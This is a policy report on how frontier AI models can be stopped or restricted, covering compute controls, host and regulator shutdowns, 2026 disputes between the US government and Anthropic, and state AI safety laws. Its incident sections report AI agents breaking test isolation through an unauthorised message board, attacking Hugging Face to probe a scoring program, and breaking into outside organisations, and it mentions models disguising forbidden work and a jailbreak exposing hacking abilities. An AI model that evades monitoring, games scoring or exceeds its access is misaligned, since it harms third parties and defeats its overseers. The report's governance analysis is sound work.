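This provides raw evidence, from which somebody still has to work out whether the operator ran what it declared. The paper builds on an earlier proposal to limit traffic with networking equipment outside the chips, allowing some kinds of work and preventing others. Training on many chips generally requires them to exchange far more data than answering questions does, so a low-bandwidth connection could prevent training while still letting the chips answer questions. The cap on outgoing weights also works by limiting data transfer, but here the limit restricts the cluster's owner.

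Software that classifies workloads would intrude less on permitted work, but *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research* (2026) describes two problems with it. Users, or the AI models themselves, might disguise forbidden work as permitted work. Also, because running a model takes relatively few chips, the method gives high confidence only if it covers virtually all the relevant clusters.

False alarms would be a third problem. If a classifier caught 99 percent of forbidden jobs and wrongly flagged 1 percent of permitted ones, a cluster running 10,000 jobs a day, one of them forbidden, would produce about 101 alarms a day, of which about 100 would be false. Inspectors would need a second, slower test for each alarm, and the operator would have to show them a lot of permitted work.

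*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, would have inspectors continuously monitor declared clusters on site. If the available methods could not give enough assurance, the owner would have to switch the chips off, and inspectors would verify that they stayed off, which takes little expertise. The rule would also give owners a reason to accept better monitoring, since their expensive chips would otherwise sit idle. But it would only apply to clusters that inspectors know about, and no state has agreed to it.

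### The host's switch and the regulator's order

A compute host can stop a model on its own premises without any of these mechanisms, by ending the customer's jobs, blocking the account or cutting the power. A regulator generally has to tell someone else to do it. The table compares the two on the measures of intervention from the beginning of this report, with estimates of how each would have to act.

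| | Compute host | Regulator |
|---|---|---|
| Time to stop | Minutes, once the host has decided | Hours at best; much longer if it must find the copies or go to court |
| Breadth | One account, one model or a whole building, but only its own | Potentially every copy in the country |
| Reversibility | Easy, unless the host deletes files | Easy in law, though customers may have left |
| Authority | Its contract with the developer | Statute, which usually stops at the border |

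A cloud host can stop a model quickly, but only on its own machines. If a developer runs its service on three clouds and loses one, it can move some customers to the other two, so an outsider who wants the model stopped needs all three hosts to act. On Amazon Bedrock, even the developer may have to ask the host to stop the copy that serves customers. No host can stop a model from running elsewhere once someone else has the weights, and if the weights are published, anyone can copy them.

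Better security makes the developer more dependent on its host. With a cap of 1 megabit per second, moving the one-terabyte model to another provider over the network takes three months. The only quick alternative is to carry it out on a disk, which requires the host's permission. The host could withhold that permission in a price dispute as easily as in an emergency. Confidential computing does not help the developer here, because it stops the host from reading the weights but not from cutting the power.

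A regulator that works well with a few large hosts can combine its legal authority with their ability to act quickly. It has to know which hosts to call, so location checks and workload records matter even where they cannot stop anything. It also relies on companies that lose revenue with every hour of a shutdown. It has no such help abroad unless the other government agrees.

In principle, regulators could disable chips remotely. Under the Chip Security Act, officials who found that a shipment had been diverted would know where the chips were but could not disable them. Foster says he will propose a stricter law in 2027, under which operators of advanced chips would need a licence and each chip would have to verify its licence before connecting. Chips would then stop working unless the issuer acted. The issuer could therefore stop any laboratory, hospital or bank from using such chips, and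 a failure of the licensing servers could shut down all the chips.

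## Case reports: governments, cloud companies and developers in 2026

In 2026 the US government acted against Anthropic twice, for nearly opposite reasons. In February and March the Department of War (the government's new name for the Department of Defense) took steps to remove Anthropic's Claude models from its systems because Anthropic would not lift two restrictions on their use. In June the Commerce Department cut off access to two newer Claude models, apparently because it thought users could bypass their restrictions. Both cases are examples of supervised custody. Congress had written no law for either situation, so officials relied on statutes about military purchasing and exports.

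### Two limits on military use

American intelligence and defence agencies have used Claude since 2024. In March 2025 the Department of War began using Claude Gov, a version for national security work that runs on the platforms of Anthropic's partners. Anthropic's terms allowed the department to use it for offensive cyber operations and for analysing foreign intelligence, but banned mass surveillance of Americans and lethal autonomous warfare, in which weapons choose and attack targets without human involvement. Judge Rita Lin gives this account in the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), and the two sides accepted most of it.

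Anthropic had little control over Claude Gov after delivering each model to the department or a main contractor. It could not see the prompts, change the model or shut it down. A monitor scored the prompts for risk, but it could not block anything, and Anthropic could not see the scores. The two bans were only contractual promises. If an officer had used Claude for mass surveillance, Anthropic would probably have learned of it from the press, if at all.

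The department could not get the next Claude model without Anthropic. A deployed model does not change, so Anthropic has to train a replacement and hand it over to provide an improvement. Each side therefore had some leverage. Pete Hegseth, the secretary of war, told Anthropic in February that many other suppliers had never raised such concerns, implying that he could turn to them instead. He also said that Claude had "exquisite capabilities", which suggests that he did not think the others were quite as good.

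The dispute began in the autumn of 2025, when the department wanted Claude on its GenAI.mil platform and asked for a clause permitting "all lawful uses". Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept the two bans. Dario Amodei argued in emails that Claude was not reliable enough for autonomous weapons, and that existing law did not account for the surveillance AI makes possible. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated for the department, later described a meeting on 4 December. By his account, Anthropic's leaders expected the department to call them in real time whenever it needed an exception to one of the bans.

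Lin found no evidence that Anthropic had sought any part in military decisions beyond its usage policy. But if Michael's account of the meeting is right, his worry was reasonable, because a commander with minutes to act cannot wait for a company to answer the phone.

On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic until 5 pm on 27 February to accept the clause. If it refused, he would either label it a supply chain risk and shut it out, or use the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the bans. Lin pointed out that the first threat implied the company was a danger to national security, while the second implied it was essential. Anthropic refused on 26 February.

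### The ban came before the reasons

At 3:47 pm on 27 February, President Trump posted on social media that every federal agency must immediately stop using Anthropic's technology, but he gave departments such as Hegseth's six months to phase it out. A little over an hour later, Hegseth posted that no company doing business with the military could conduct any commercial activity with Anthropic. Several agencies began cutting off access the same day.

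The department wrote its reasons afterwards. Michael's four-page memorandum is dated the following Monday, 2 March, and Hegseth signed the formal determination on Tuesday. On Wednesday morning Michael emailed Anthropic about the draft contract: "I think we are very close here." Lin found the email hard to reconcile with the memorandum, which called the company hostile and an unacceptable threat.

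Trump and Hegseth announced the ban in an afternoon, but the department gave its own offices 180 days to remove Claude. The military used Anthropic's models in the war with Iran even after the talks had collapsed, according to a CNBC report relayed in Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). A state that has built a model into its operations cannot drop it immediately, and the developer keeps some bargaining power until the state has a replacement.

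Hegseth's post also went far beyond military software. It would have forced any cloud company with military customers to choose between those customers and Anthropic, threatening Anthropic's supply of computing power as well as its sales. Anthropic estimated that it would lose 50 to 100 percent of its revenue from defence contractors and similar clients, and several billion dollars of total revenue in 2026. The government did not rebut these figures. The National Law Review's *Anthropic v. DoW* explains that the government also conceded that no statute allowed such a boycott.

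### Two statutes and two courts

Anthropic received two letters on 4 March, each invoking a different statute, according to Mondaq's *Developments In Anthropic Challenges To Department Of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*. It had to challenge them in different courts and filed both cases on 9 March.

| | 10 U.S.C. § 3252 | 41 U.S.C. § 4713 |
|---|---|---|
| Court | Federal district court in San Francisco | Federal appeals court in Washington (D.C. Circuit) |
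| Who can create the risk | An "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a national security system | "Any person" able to deny, disrupt or manipulate the technology |
| Early request to suspend the measure | Granted in March | Refused on 8 April |
| Ruling | For Anthropic, 27 August | For the department, 2–1, 25 September |
| Did the department retaliate for speech? | Yes | No, it acted because Anthropic refused its contract terms |
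| Effect | Agencies may not carry out the wider ban | The department may keep Claude out of its own systems, including when contractors supply them |

In San Francisco, the department's explanation changed during the case. On 17 March Michael declared that Anthropic might alter Claude or shut it off during a military operation. Anthropic then produced evidence that it had no technical means to do either, and a week later Michael wrote only about the risk in model updates. By the summer the department said its concern was that Anthropic might "poison" a future version.

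The concern had some basis, because tampering of that kind could be hard to detect. But cloud companies and the department test each new Claude model before anyone uses it for operations, and the record contained no explanation of why those tests would miss the tampering. The government also conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The remaining reason was that officials did not trust Anthropic, and Lin concluded that this was because the company had criticised them in public. She ruled that the measures violated Anthropic's rights to free speech and due process, and that the designation did not fit a statute about sabotage. The department could still choose another supplier.

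The judges in Washington were more deferential from the start. In April they refused to suspend the exclusion, weighing a "relatively contained" financial harm to one company against judges managing military procurement during a war, according to the Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*. At the hearing in May, Judge Gregory Katsas raised a concern that applies to every language model, with or without a usage policy. He worried that Claude "might not work in ways the government wants it to work", as Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reported.

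Katsas wrote the majority opinion, which Judge Neomi Rao joined. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) quotes the opinion's finding that the department had "ample support" for seeing a national security risk in the continued use of Claude. The majority read "manipulate" in the statute as "arrange, operate, or control", so the department did not have to show bad intentions. The law, the majority wrote, "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it". Anthropic's petition for a rehearing quotes these passages, according to The Vanguard USA's *Anthropic seeks D.C. Circuit rehearing on supply chain label*.

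Judge Karen Henderson dissented. According to PJ Media's *Claude’s Ethical Limits Just Lost to Pentagon Procurement Law* (2026), she thought the majority had stretched "manipulate" beyond what Congress intended. The article also describes a record of Claude refusing some government requests about threat assessments, classified documents and intercepted material describing violence. Those refusals support the department's complaint that commanders could not count on the model. But that complaint is about how Anthropic trained the model, so lifting the two contractual bans would not have resolved it.

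The two rulings differ on motive, but both can stand because they apply different statutes. Anthropic argues in its petition that the Washington majority turned a law about hostile foreigners into one that "presumptively reaches every government contractor". That seems a correct reading of the majority's logic, at least for contractors whose terms or safeguards limit what the department can do with their technology. A department should be free to turn down a product whose conditions it dislikes, but it doesn't need to call the seller a security risk to do so. The label also stops contractors from building the product into the systems they supply.

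On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case. Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid* that the government opposed the request on 18 November, arguing that the case raised no legal questions of broad significance. Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, thinks a rehearing likely because in three major cases since 2018 the court reversed rulings that had favoured the executive, though three cases are little evidence for a forecast. The exclusion remains in force, and Michael said on 20 November that the department was not using Claude for "war activities".

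Hegseth has had to account for his decision more fully than most officials who restrict a technology. In Bovens's terms, two courts questioned him, judged his conduct and could impose consequences. But Anthropic saw the documents behind the determination only after it sued, and the judgments took between five and seven months. Lin's remedies cancel the measures and forbid agencies to repeat them, but they penalise no one.

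The lawsuits also changed the bargaining. Hegseth had said that other suppliers raised no such concerns, but employees of OpenAI and Google, acting in their personal capacities, filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Technology trade associations also supported the company in TechNet's *Consent Amici Curiae Brief of Industry Trade Associations in Support of Petitioner* (2026). A rival that takes over Anthropic's military work has to take the same statute into account if it ever wants limits of its own.

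### The letter of 12 June

Anthropic launched Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, two versions of the same underlying model, on 9 June 2026. Fable 5 went to the general public, and Mythos 5, which lacks some of Fable 5's safeguards, went to far fewer customers, according to Greenberg Traurig's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*. Anthropic kept the weights of both.

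At 5:21 pm Washington time on Friday 12 June, Anthropic received a US government order to suspend access to Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 for every foreign national, inside or outside the United States, including its own employees. Anthropic wrote in its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) that it had to disable both models for all customers to be sure of complying. Mitchell (2026) explains in *Anthropic restores Claude Fable 5 & Mythos 5 access* that the company could not check users' nationality in real time. Older Claude models stayed available.

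The warning reportedly came from Amazon, which sells access to Claude through its cloud service. Axios' *Anthropic-U.S. battle highlights AI power struggle* reports that Amazon told US officials, including Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, about a jailbreak that could get past Fable 5's guardrails and expose its hacking abilities. Bessent was already close to the Mythos launch because large American banks planned to use the model. Axios relied at least partly on unnamed sources. Anthropic's statement mentions one potential jailbreak known to the government but does not name Amazon.

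If the report is accurate, a cloud company triggered the removal of a model from every platform without using its own power to cut off a customer. A host is well placed to notice problems with a model, but Amazon also develops models that compete with Claude, so it may have had a commercial interest in the result, whatever its motive. An official who gets such a warning needs a way to check it independently of the company that gave it.

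Anthropic thought this jailbreak was minor. By its account, the method was essentially to ask the model to read a particular codebase and fix the flaws. In the demonstration Anthropic reviewed, this had revealed a few simple, known vulnerabilities, which other public models, including OpenAI's GPT-5.5, could find without any bypass. The government had given Anthropic only verbal evidence. Anthropic has an obvious interest in this account, and the government's letter contained no details to compare with it.

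Anthropic also argued that if a narrow jailbreak justified recalling a model used by hundreds of millions of people, nobody could release a frontier model, since no developer can yet prevent every jailbreak. This is a good argument against the standard the government seemed to apply, but it is less reassuring as an argument for release, because a developer that expects someone to find a universal jailbreak eventually, as Anthropic does, is relying on its monitoring to catch the attackers in time.

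Anthropic had 90 minutes to take the models down, according to Axios, which is remarkably fast for a regulator. That speed was possible because one company controlled access to both models and obeyed at once. Stopping the models took longer when measured from the first sign of trouble, but at most about three days if Amazon found the jailbreak after the launch.

The government acted quickly and broadly. It was worried about foreign hackers, but it also cut off American hospitals and schools, along with companies whose software called Fable 5 automatically. The ban on Anthropic's foreign employees could also have slowed the repair if any of them worked on the safeguards.

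### Is a model's answer an export?

The letter was the government's first known use of export controls against a particular frontier model, according to Greenberg Traurig. Bloomberg published the letter on 16 June, and Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* examines its legal basis. The letter was an "is informed" notice, which the Commerce Department's export office can use to tell one company, confidentially, that it now needs a licence for a certain kind of export. The letter treated both sending the model outside the United States and releasing it to a foreign national as exports.

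Lawyers call the second a deemed export. If a company in California shows controlled technology or source code to a French engineer in its own office, the law may treat that as shipping it to France. The rule applies only to a "release" of the technology, so the case depends on what counts as a release.

When someone uses Fable 5 over the internet, they send a prompt and get back an answer, while the weights, design and source code stay on the server. In 2016 the export office explained that potential access to a technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. The office has also treated cloud computing as a service outside the export rules. On this view, the letter could properly apply to foreign employees who work directly with the weights, but not to customers who only ask the model questions.

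The Harvard Law Review essay addresses the government's likely reply that access can amount to release because of distillation, in which someone puts a huge number of questions to a model and trains another model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that the Chinese developer DeepSeek and others extract its models' abilities this way, which helps the government's argument. The essay responds by comparing distillation to reverse engineering ordinary software. A skilled engineer can sometimes work backwards from a finished program to its source code, yet the deemed-export rule expressly excludes finished programs. By the same reasoning, the essay argues, the possibility of distillation should not make a chat with a model count as a release.

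Another difficulty with the distillation argument is that the reported alarm was about using Fable 5 to find security holes, which has nothing to do with distillation. The danger would lie in the answers themselves. According to the essay, Alan Rozenshtein, a law professor, has suggested a theory that fits better. An individual answer might count as controlled technology if it contained information necessary for making something that the export rules already restrict. Every answer reaches the user, so there would be no dispute about release. But the letter named the models, not particular answers, and did not identify any restricted item that the answers would help to make.

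The regulation cited in the letter was also a poor fit, because it covers military intelligence users from specific countries, including Russia, China and Venezuela, whereas the letter covered foreign nationals in general. The government did not explain in the letter what military intelligence use the models made possible. It also cited a provision that lets agencies set interim controls on emerging technology essential to national security. That provision matches the government's stated purpose better, but it still does not make access an export.

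Other laws would not have solved the problem. A Biden administration rule would have added model weights to the list of controlled items, but the Trump administration rescinded it in May 2025. Sanctions law covers some cloud services, but it comes from a different statute, which exempts "informational materials", and these may include a model's answers.

The export rules have a similar exception for software already widely disseminated. According to the essay, Anthropic could plausibly have invoked it. A developer that had published its weights would seem to have a stronger claim to it than one that kept them on its own servers, so the law would give the government the least power over the models that are hardest to recall.

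The essay concludes that the legal basis for the letter is novel and uncertain. A company called Legion Legaltech sued the government on 23 June, but a court may never have to decide the question now that the restrictions are gone. Whether access to a hosted model is an export matters a great deal for supervised custody. If it is, the Commerce Department can use a confidential letter to restrict foreigners' use of any hosted American model, and a developer that cannot sort its users by nationality will have to switch the model off. If it is not, the department can control who gets the weights but, under these rules, not who uses a hosted model.

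### Eighteen days later

Anthropic restored Fable 5 on 1 July, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*, after the Commerce Department lifted the controls. Customers had been without it for about 18 days. The department's terms for lifting the controls are harder to establish than the date. They matter because a developer that accepts conditions to get its model back takes on new duties that perhaps only it and the government know about.

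Mythos 5, the version with fewer safeguards, came back before Fable 5 for a group of American organisations, with separate government approval. This makes sense if officials trusted their knowledge of who the users were more than the safeguards that Fable 5 relies on to serve unknown users.

Restoring the service was technically easy because the weights still existed. Customers still had to deal with the interruption, and Greenberg Traurig advised them to find out which internal tools called the two models and to prepare for similar controls on other models. A business that has set up a substitute depends less on Anthropic afterward.

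Nobody had to answer for the June order the way Hegseth had to answer for his. Officials made the decision in secret and withdrew it before any court had tested it. Amazon had no duty to explain its warning to the customers who lost access. Critics who spoke to Axios complained about the lack of a process, but not all of them objected to the government having such a power. Anthropic also said the government should be able to block unsafe models, under a statute with clear and fair procedures.

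Helen Toner, who directs Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, told Axios that evaluators should assess each company's most capable models regularly, perhaps every quarter, whether or not the company plans to release them. Checks tied to a release face commercial pressure to finish quickly. They also miss models that a company uses only internally, which staff can misuse or a thief can copy.

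### Review under an unpublished framework

Executive Order 14409 provides for review of frontier models before release, under a framework the government has not published. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 to a restricted group of users first. OpenAI held the weights throughout, so this is another case of supervised custody, with the state involved before the public has the model.

Whether such a review amounts to licensing depends on what happens to a developer that does not wait for the result. Under a licensing law, releasing without permission is an offence. An executive order is much weaker, because agencies can impose penalties only if a statute authorises them. Lin relied on that principle in August when she ruled against eight civilian agencies that had cut off Anthropic at the president's direction. A developer that ignored the reviewers would therefore face little legal risk under the order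 itself.

In practice, a developer that refused the review might risk a lot. The June letter showed that officials can find a legal basis to act at short notice, and that a developer will take its model down before disputing the demand. Those 18 days give companies a strong reason to cooperate with a review they could lawfully refuse. The review would then work much like a licence, but without the published criteria, deadlines and right of appeal that usually come with one.

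A restricted first release fits this explanation, but it could also reflect a company's own caution, since Anthropic limited Mythos 5 before any letter arrived. Until the framework is published, outsiders cannot tell which conditions came from the reviewers or whether a competitor would face the same ones.

### Developers that stopped themselves

Starting in August 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some of their own work after incidents with their models. Scripps News reported that Anthropic was also delaying the release of advanced models late in the year while it improved its security. A developer can pause work or delay a release without a statute, a letter or anyone else's consent.

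The same company also decides what the pause covers and when it ends. If it delays a release, the model still exists and staff may go on using it, so the dangers that Toner described remain. Customers notice when a promised model fails to appear, but outsiders have little way to tell whether a training run has stopped or restarted. The public therefore learns that a pause has ended when the company says so, and the company may resume one kind of work while another is still on hold.

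Self-restraint also costs a developer money when its competitors carry on. Anthropic has had public shareholders since it listed on Nasdaq on 19 November in an offering that raised 81.3 billion dollars, according to Adevărul's *Conflictul dintre Pentagon și compania care dezvoltă Claude*. Shareholders can now demand an explanation for a pause, and many will want it to be short. That may be one reason Amodei wants the government to have the power to halt dangerous development, since an order that applied to every developer would not put the cautious ones at a disadvantage.

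### How far the cases generalise

These episodes are good evidence of what can happen. A single letter caused users around the world to lose access to a frontier model in one evening. A department with working copies of a model on its own systems still fought for months over the terms of use. Courts made a government give its reasons, which changed under questioning.

These cases are poor evidence of what is typical. Both government actions were against Anthropic, and the company's relations with the administration were already bad by June. Lin's finding of retaliation concerns the events of February and March and does not establish why the Commerce Department acted as it did three months later. Officials might have been gentler with a developer they liked, or might have phoned the company instead of taking action against it.

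Cases without a public dispute are also missing. If a government asks a developer to delay a model and the developer agrees, there may be no lawsuit, leaked letter or statement to customers. Public disputes therefore probably make supervised custody look more hostile than it usually is, and may make it look less common than it is.

None of the cases can show that an intervention prevented harm. Nobody reported a catastrophe either during the three days Fable 5 was on or while it was off, and according to Anthropic, other models with the relevant ability stayed available. A fair test would require the government's evidence about the jailbreak and some record of whether attackers switched to other models.

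The cases also come from the United States, where the leading developers, their main cloud hosts and the regulators are all under the same law, so they offer little guidance on stopping a model held abroad. They provide no evidence of how officials would stop a domestic developer that defied an order, because no developer in these cases defied one while it was in force.

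## Laws and incident records: what outsiders learn and what they can order

Congress has not passed a law on frontier models, but California, New York, Illinois and the European Union have. The White House also has a voluntary accord with the leading American developers. Much of what these texts contain is called "transparency", a word that covers four different duties: publishing a safety policy, reporting an incident, admitting an auditor, and obeying an order to change or withdraw a model. A developer can fulfill the first three while outsiders still have no way to stop its model.

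| | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 | EU AI Act | White House accord |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safety policy | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Public, with redactions | Documents for the EU's AI Office on request | Minimum internal standards |
| Incident report | State emergency office, within 15 days | Office in the financial regulator, within 72 hours | Emergency agency and attorney general, within 72 hours | AI Office and national authorities, without undue delay | No outside recipient |
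| Auditor | None | None | Yearly; the developer chooses | The European Commission may evaluate a model or appoint experts | The developer hires one |
| Order to change or withdraw a model | None | None | None | Yes, within the EU market | None |
| Highest penalty | $1 million per violation | $1 million, then $3 million | $1 million, then $3 million | 3 percent of world turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher | None |
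| Start | January 2026 | January 2027 | January 2027 for registration, January 2028 for policy and audit | August 2025 for duties, August 2026 for enforcement | Target dates in December 2026 and January 2027 |

### A policy the developer writes for itself

The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Large developers of these models, meaning those with annual revenue above $500 million, must publish a safety framework. It must explain how they decide that a model could cause a catastrophe, how they protect unreleased weights from theft, and how they manage models that only their own staff use. The law took effect on 1 January 2026, according to Goodwin's *California moves to regulate frontier AI with a focus on catastrophic risk* (2025).

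SB 53 lets the developer decide what its framework says, so California cannot require a stronger one. The attorney general can sue a large developer for up to $1 million if it breaks its own framework or misleads people about following it. But the developer may rewrite the framework at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days. The maximum penalty is also small, at 0.002 percent of annual revenue for a company with revenue of $50 billion.

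The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* and the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (SB 315) use the same thresholds and nearly the same list of contents. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final New York version on 27 March 2026 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, 2026), and the governor of Illinois signed SB 315 on 6 July (Digital Policy Alert, *Cybersecurity regulation in Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act (SB0315)*, 2026).

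From January 2027 both states will also bar large developers from developing, deploying or operating a frontier model there without a current disclosure statement. This requirement resembles a licence, but the statement need only list names, addresses, owners and contacts, and neither act lets officials refuse it because a model is dangerous. The penalty for not filing is $1,000 a day, while a company at the revenue threshold takes in about $1.4 million a day.

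The thresholds leave a gap for secretive projects. A well-funded laboratory that trains a frontier model but sells nothing does not count as large, because it has no revenue. It would have to report incidents, but it would not need a framework, and the main penalties would not apply to it. Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*, suggest using a company's annual spending on AI research or computing power instead of revenue, which would cover such a laboratory. They also doubt that training compute identifies dangerous models. OpenAI's o1-mini almost certainly fell below the 10²⁶ threshold, yet it could beat many frontier models at coding.

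Under state custody, outsiders would learn much less from these laws. All three acts exclude lawful federal activity from their definition of catastrophic risk, and New York and Illinois apply their duties to nongovernmental bodies. SB 53 also does not apply where it strictly conflicts with a developer's federal contract. If the government took over a frontier project, the project would no longer fall under the only American laws that make developers explain how they protect their weights.

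### What counts as an incident

All three states use the same four definitions of a critical safety incident that a developer has to report:

- Somebody gains access to a model's weights, alters them or copies them out without permission, and this results in death or bodily injury.
- A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm. The threshold is death or serious injury to more than 50 people, or more than $1 billion in property damage.
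- The developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
- A model deceives its developer to get round controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke this, in a way that demonstrates materially increased catastrophic risk.

A foreign intelligence service could therefore steal a complete frontier model, and the developer would probably not have to tell any of the three states unless someone was hurt. For anyone concerned with custody, this is the most serious gap in the laws. The whistleblower chapter of California's act uses a wider definition, which counts a theft of weights even if it damages only property.

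The deadlines for reporting an incident differ in length and in when they start. California gives a developer 15 days from discovering the incident. New York and Illinois give developers 72 hours from learning enough to reasonably believe that one has occurred, which makes it harder to postpone the report by investigating slowly. If an incident poses an imminent risk of death or serious injury, all three states require the developer to alert a suitable authority within 24 hours.

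The public will not see the reports, because all three states exempt them from freedom-of-information laws. The states will publish only annual summaries without names, beginning in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. California's law allows copies to go to the legislature, the governor, the federal government and state agencies. It does not mention foreign governments, although a model running in California can break into computers in other countries.

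### Two breaches and their dates

Two incidents in the summer of 2026 show how long outsiders waited. Between 11 and 13 July, OpenAI agents being tested for hacking ability broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data for other developers. The other was the access to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme.

| | Hugging Face | Medicare |
|---|---|---|
| Occurred | 11–13 July | 18 June |
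| Discovered | Hugging Face, by 16 July; OpenAI recognised its agents' part on 20 July | OpenAI knew in August |
| Disclosed | Hugging Face announced the attack on 16 July; OpenAI and outside investigators published reports on 26 August | OpenAI told the Australian government on 10 September |

Hugging Face announced the break-in four days before OpenAI worked out that its own agents were probably responsible. The first useful disclosure came from the victim, which has no duties under the three state acts when another company's model attacks it.

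The Australian government waited 84 days to learn of the access. OpenAI became aware of it sometime in August, 44 to 74 days into that period, and reported it 10 to 40 days later. New York's 72-hour limit, had it applied, would have brought the news forward by at least a week. But most of the delay came before OpenAI knew, and a reporting deadline doesn't shorten that part.

SB 53 probably did not require a report of either incident, since nobody has reported deaths, injuries or damage on the scale the statute requires. *California's first AI safety law didn't cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that SB 53 did not cover the Hugging Face attack, which Scott Wiener, the state senator behind the law, calls a mistake. The clause on deception comes closest to applying, because agents that should have been isolated from each other used an unauthorised message board, which subverted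 OpenAI's controls. But a lawyer could argue that breaking isolation is not deception, or that the attack did not demonstrate a materially higher risk of catastrophe.

Governor Gavin Newsom had vetoed a stricter bill, SB 1047, in 2024. It would have required reports when weights escaped or a model acted on its own in a way that demonstrably raised the risk of critical harm, even if nobody had been hurt. That wording would have fit the events of summer 2026 better.

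OpenAI has since asked California to strengthen SB 53. According to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*, the company wants developers to monitor models during training and evaluation for conduct that could get past another company's security and expose confidential information. This would cover the Hugging Face attack. It would also address the period before an incident is discovered, because the reporting deadline never starts for a developer that does not look for incidents.

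The problem was not confined to one company. Anthropic announced on 30 July that Claude models had broken into three outside organisations during misconfigured tests going back to April, Anadolu Agency reported. These failures also happened during evaluation, before or apart from any release to customers, when outsiders lack their usual warning sign, a misbehaving product.

### What the investigators could see

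On 26 August, METR, a research organisation that measures what AI systems can do, published its own account of the Hugging Face attack. It found that about 1,200 agents had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on the unauthorised board, and about 700 of them had joined the attack. The attack seemed aimed mainly at learning how the test's scoring program worked, rather than at stealing the answers.

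METR could hardly have reached these findings without records of what the agents wrote and did. Access to such records matters because the result of an agent's work may not show how the agent reached it. Sayash Kapoor, a computer scientist, told the Associated Press (*Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting*, 2026) that an evaluator who only checks whether an agent booked the right flight can miss a huge mistake along the way.

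But SB 53 gave METR no right to see the records, so METR depended on OpenAI to provide them. METR could publish findings that embarrassed OpenAI, which gives its account some credibility. But it could not compel the company to hand over a missing log, so its account is more reliable about what the records contain than about whether they are complete.

In September Amodei promised to let outside evaluators work inside Anthropic, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said his company would do the same, according to the news agency ANI. An embedded evaluator could have asked in May about the unauthorised traffic that OpenAI's engineers saw that month, instead of reconstructing events in August. But the arrangement has the same weakness as METR's investigation, because the companies can limit evaluators' access or stop using them, as the Associated Press points out. Evaluators who rely on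 a company for office space, system access and future contracts also have reasons to avoid confronting it.

Illinois will be the first state to require audits. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that neither California nor New York requires them. From January 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor every year and provide all the materials the auditor reasonably needs, including unredacted documents. Neither side may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's payment may not depend on the result. The developer must publish a redacted version of the auditor's report within 30 days of receiving it.

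The developer still chooses and pays the auditor, and can choose another one next year. The auditor judges only whether the developer has substantially complied with the act, which includes following its own framework, so a developer with a weak framework could follow it and get a clean report. Akerman, a law firm, compares the law to securities regulation, which makes companies disclose facts and leaves buyers to judge them. Under the law, Illinois can check whether companies keep their promises, but it does not decide which models are acceptable.

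The auditor will also know more than the state. The Illinois General Assembly entitles the emergency agency and the attorney general to the auditor's report only with the developer's redactions. The attorney general may therefore have to sue for penalties without some of the material seen by the auditor, who cannot impose penalties.

Annual audits are also too infrequent to catch a sudden problem. If something goes wrong at a random time, the next audit is six months away on average, whereas the attack on Hugging Face took three days. Auditors can find out whether a developer has good monitoring, but the developer's own staff have to detect sudden problems.

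Other lawmakers are considering ways to make auditors less dependent on developers. DLA Piper (2026) describes a federal discussion draft, the Great American AI Act, under which the government would license and oversee the organisations that carry out audits. The government could then revoke the licence of an auditor that approved everything, but it might also revoke the licence of an auditor it disliked. That risk is a real concern because a court found this year that the Department of War had retaliated against Anthropic for its speech.

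### An accord without a penalty

President Trump and the leaders of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House accord on 29 September 2026. Trump called it "morally binding", according to the Associated Press's *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development*. The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes its four layers: controls on what models do during training and deployment, an internal team that checks the controls, an outside auditor or evaluator, and an independent board committee that receives their reports.

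The 3 December meeting set target dates for the auditors and board committees. CNA reported that the companies at the meeting also agreed to form the internal teams by 31 December and to announce by the same date how they will keep models from entering other systems in unexpected ways. Minimum internal standards are due by 31 January 2027.

These controls are broader than those of SB 53 in one useful respect. They cover models during training and are supposed to prevent unintended hacking, so they apply to the conduct in the Hugging Face attack. But the auditors report to a committee of the company's own board, and the four layers don't entitle the public or a regulator to see the reports. The administration has not said how it will monitor the companies either. If a company misses the January date, outsiders will be able to do little more than criticise it.

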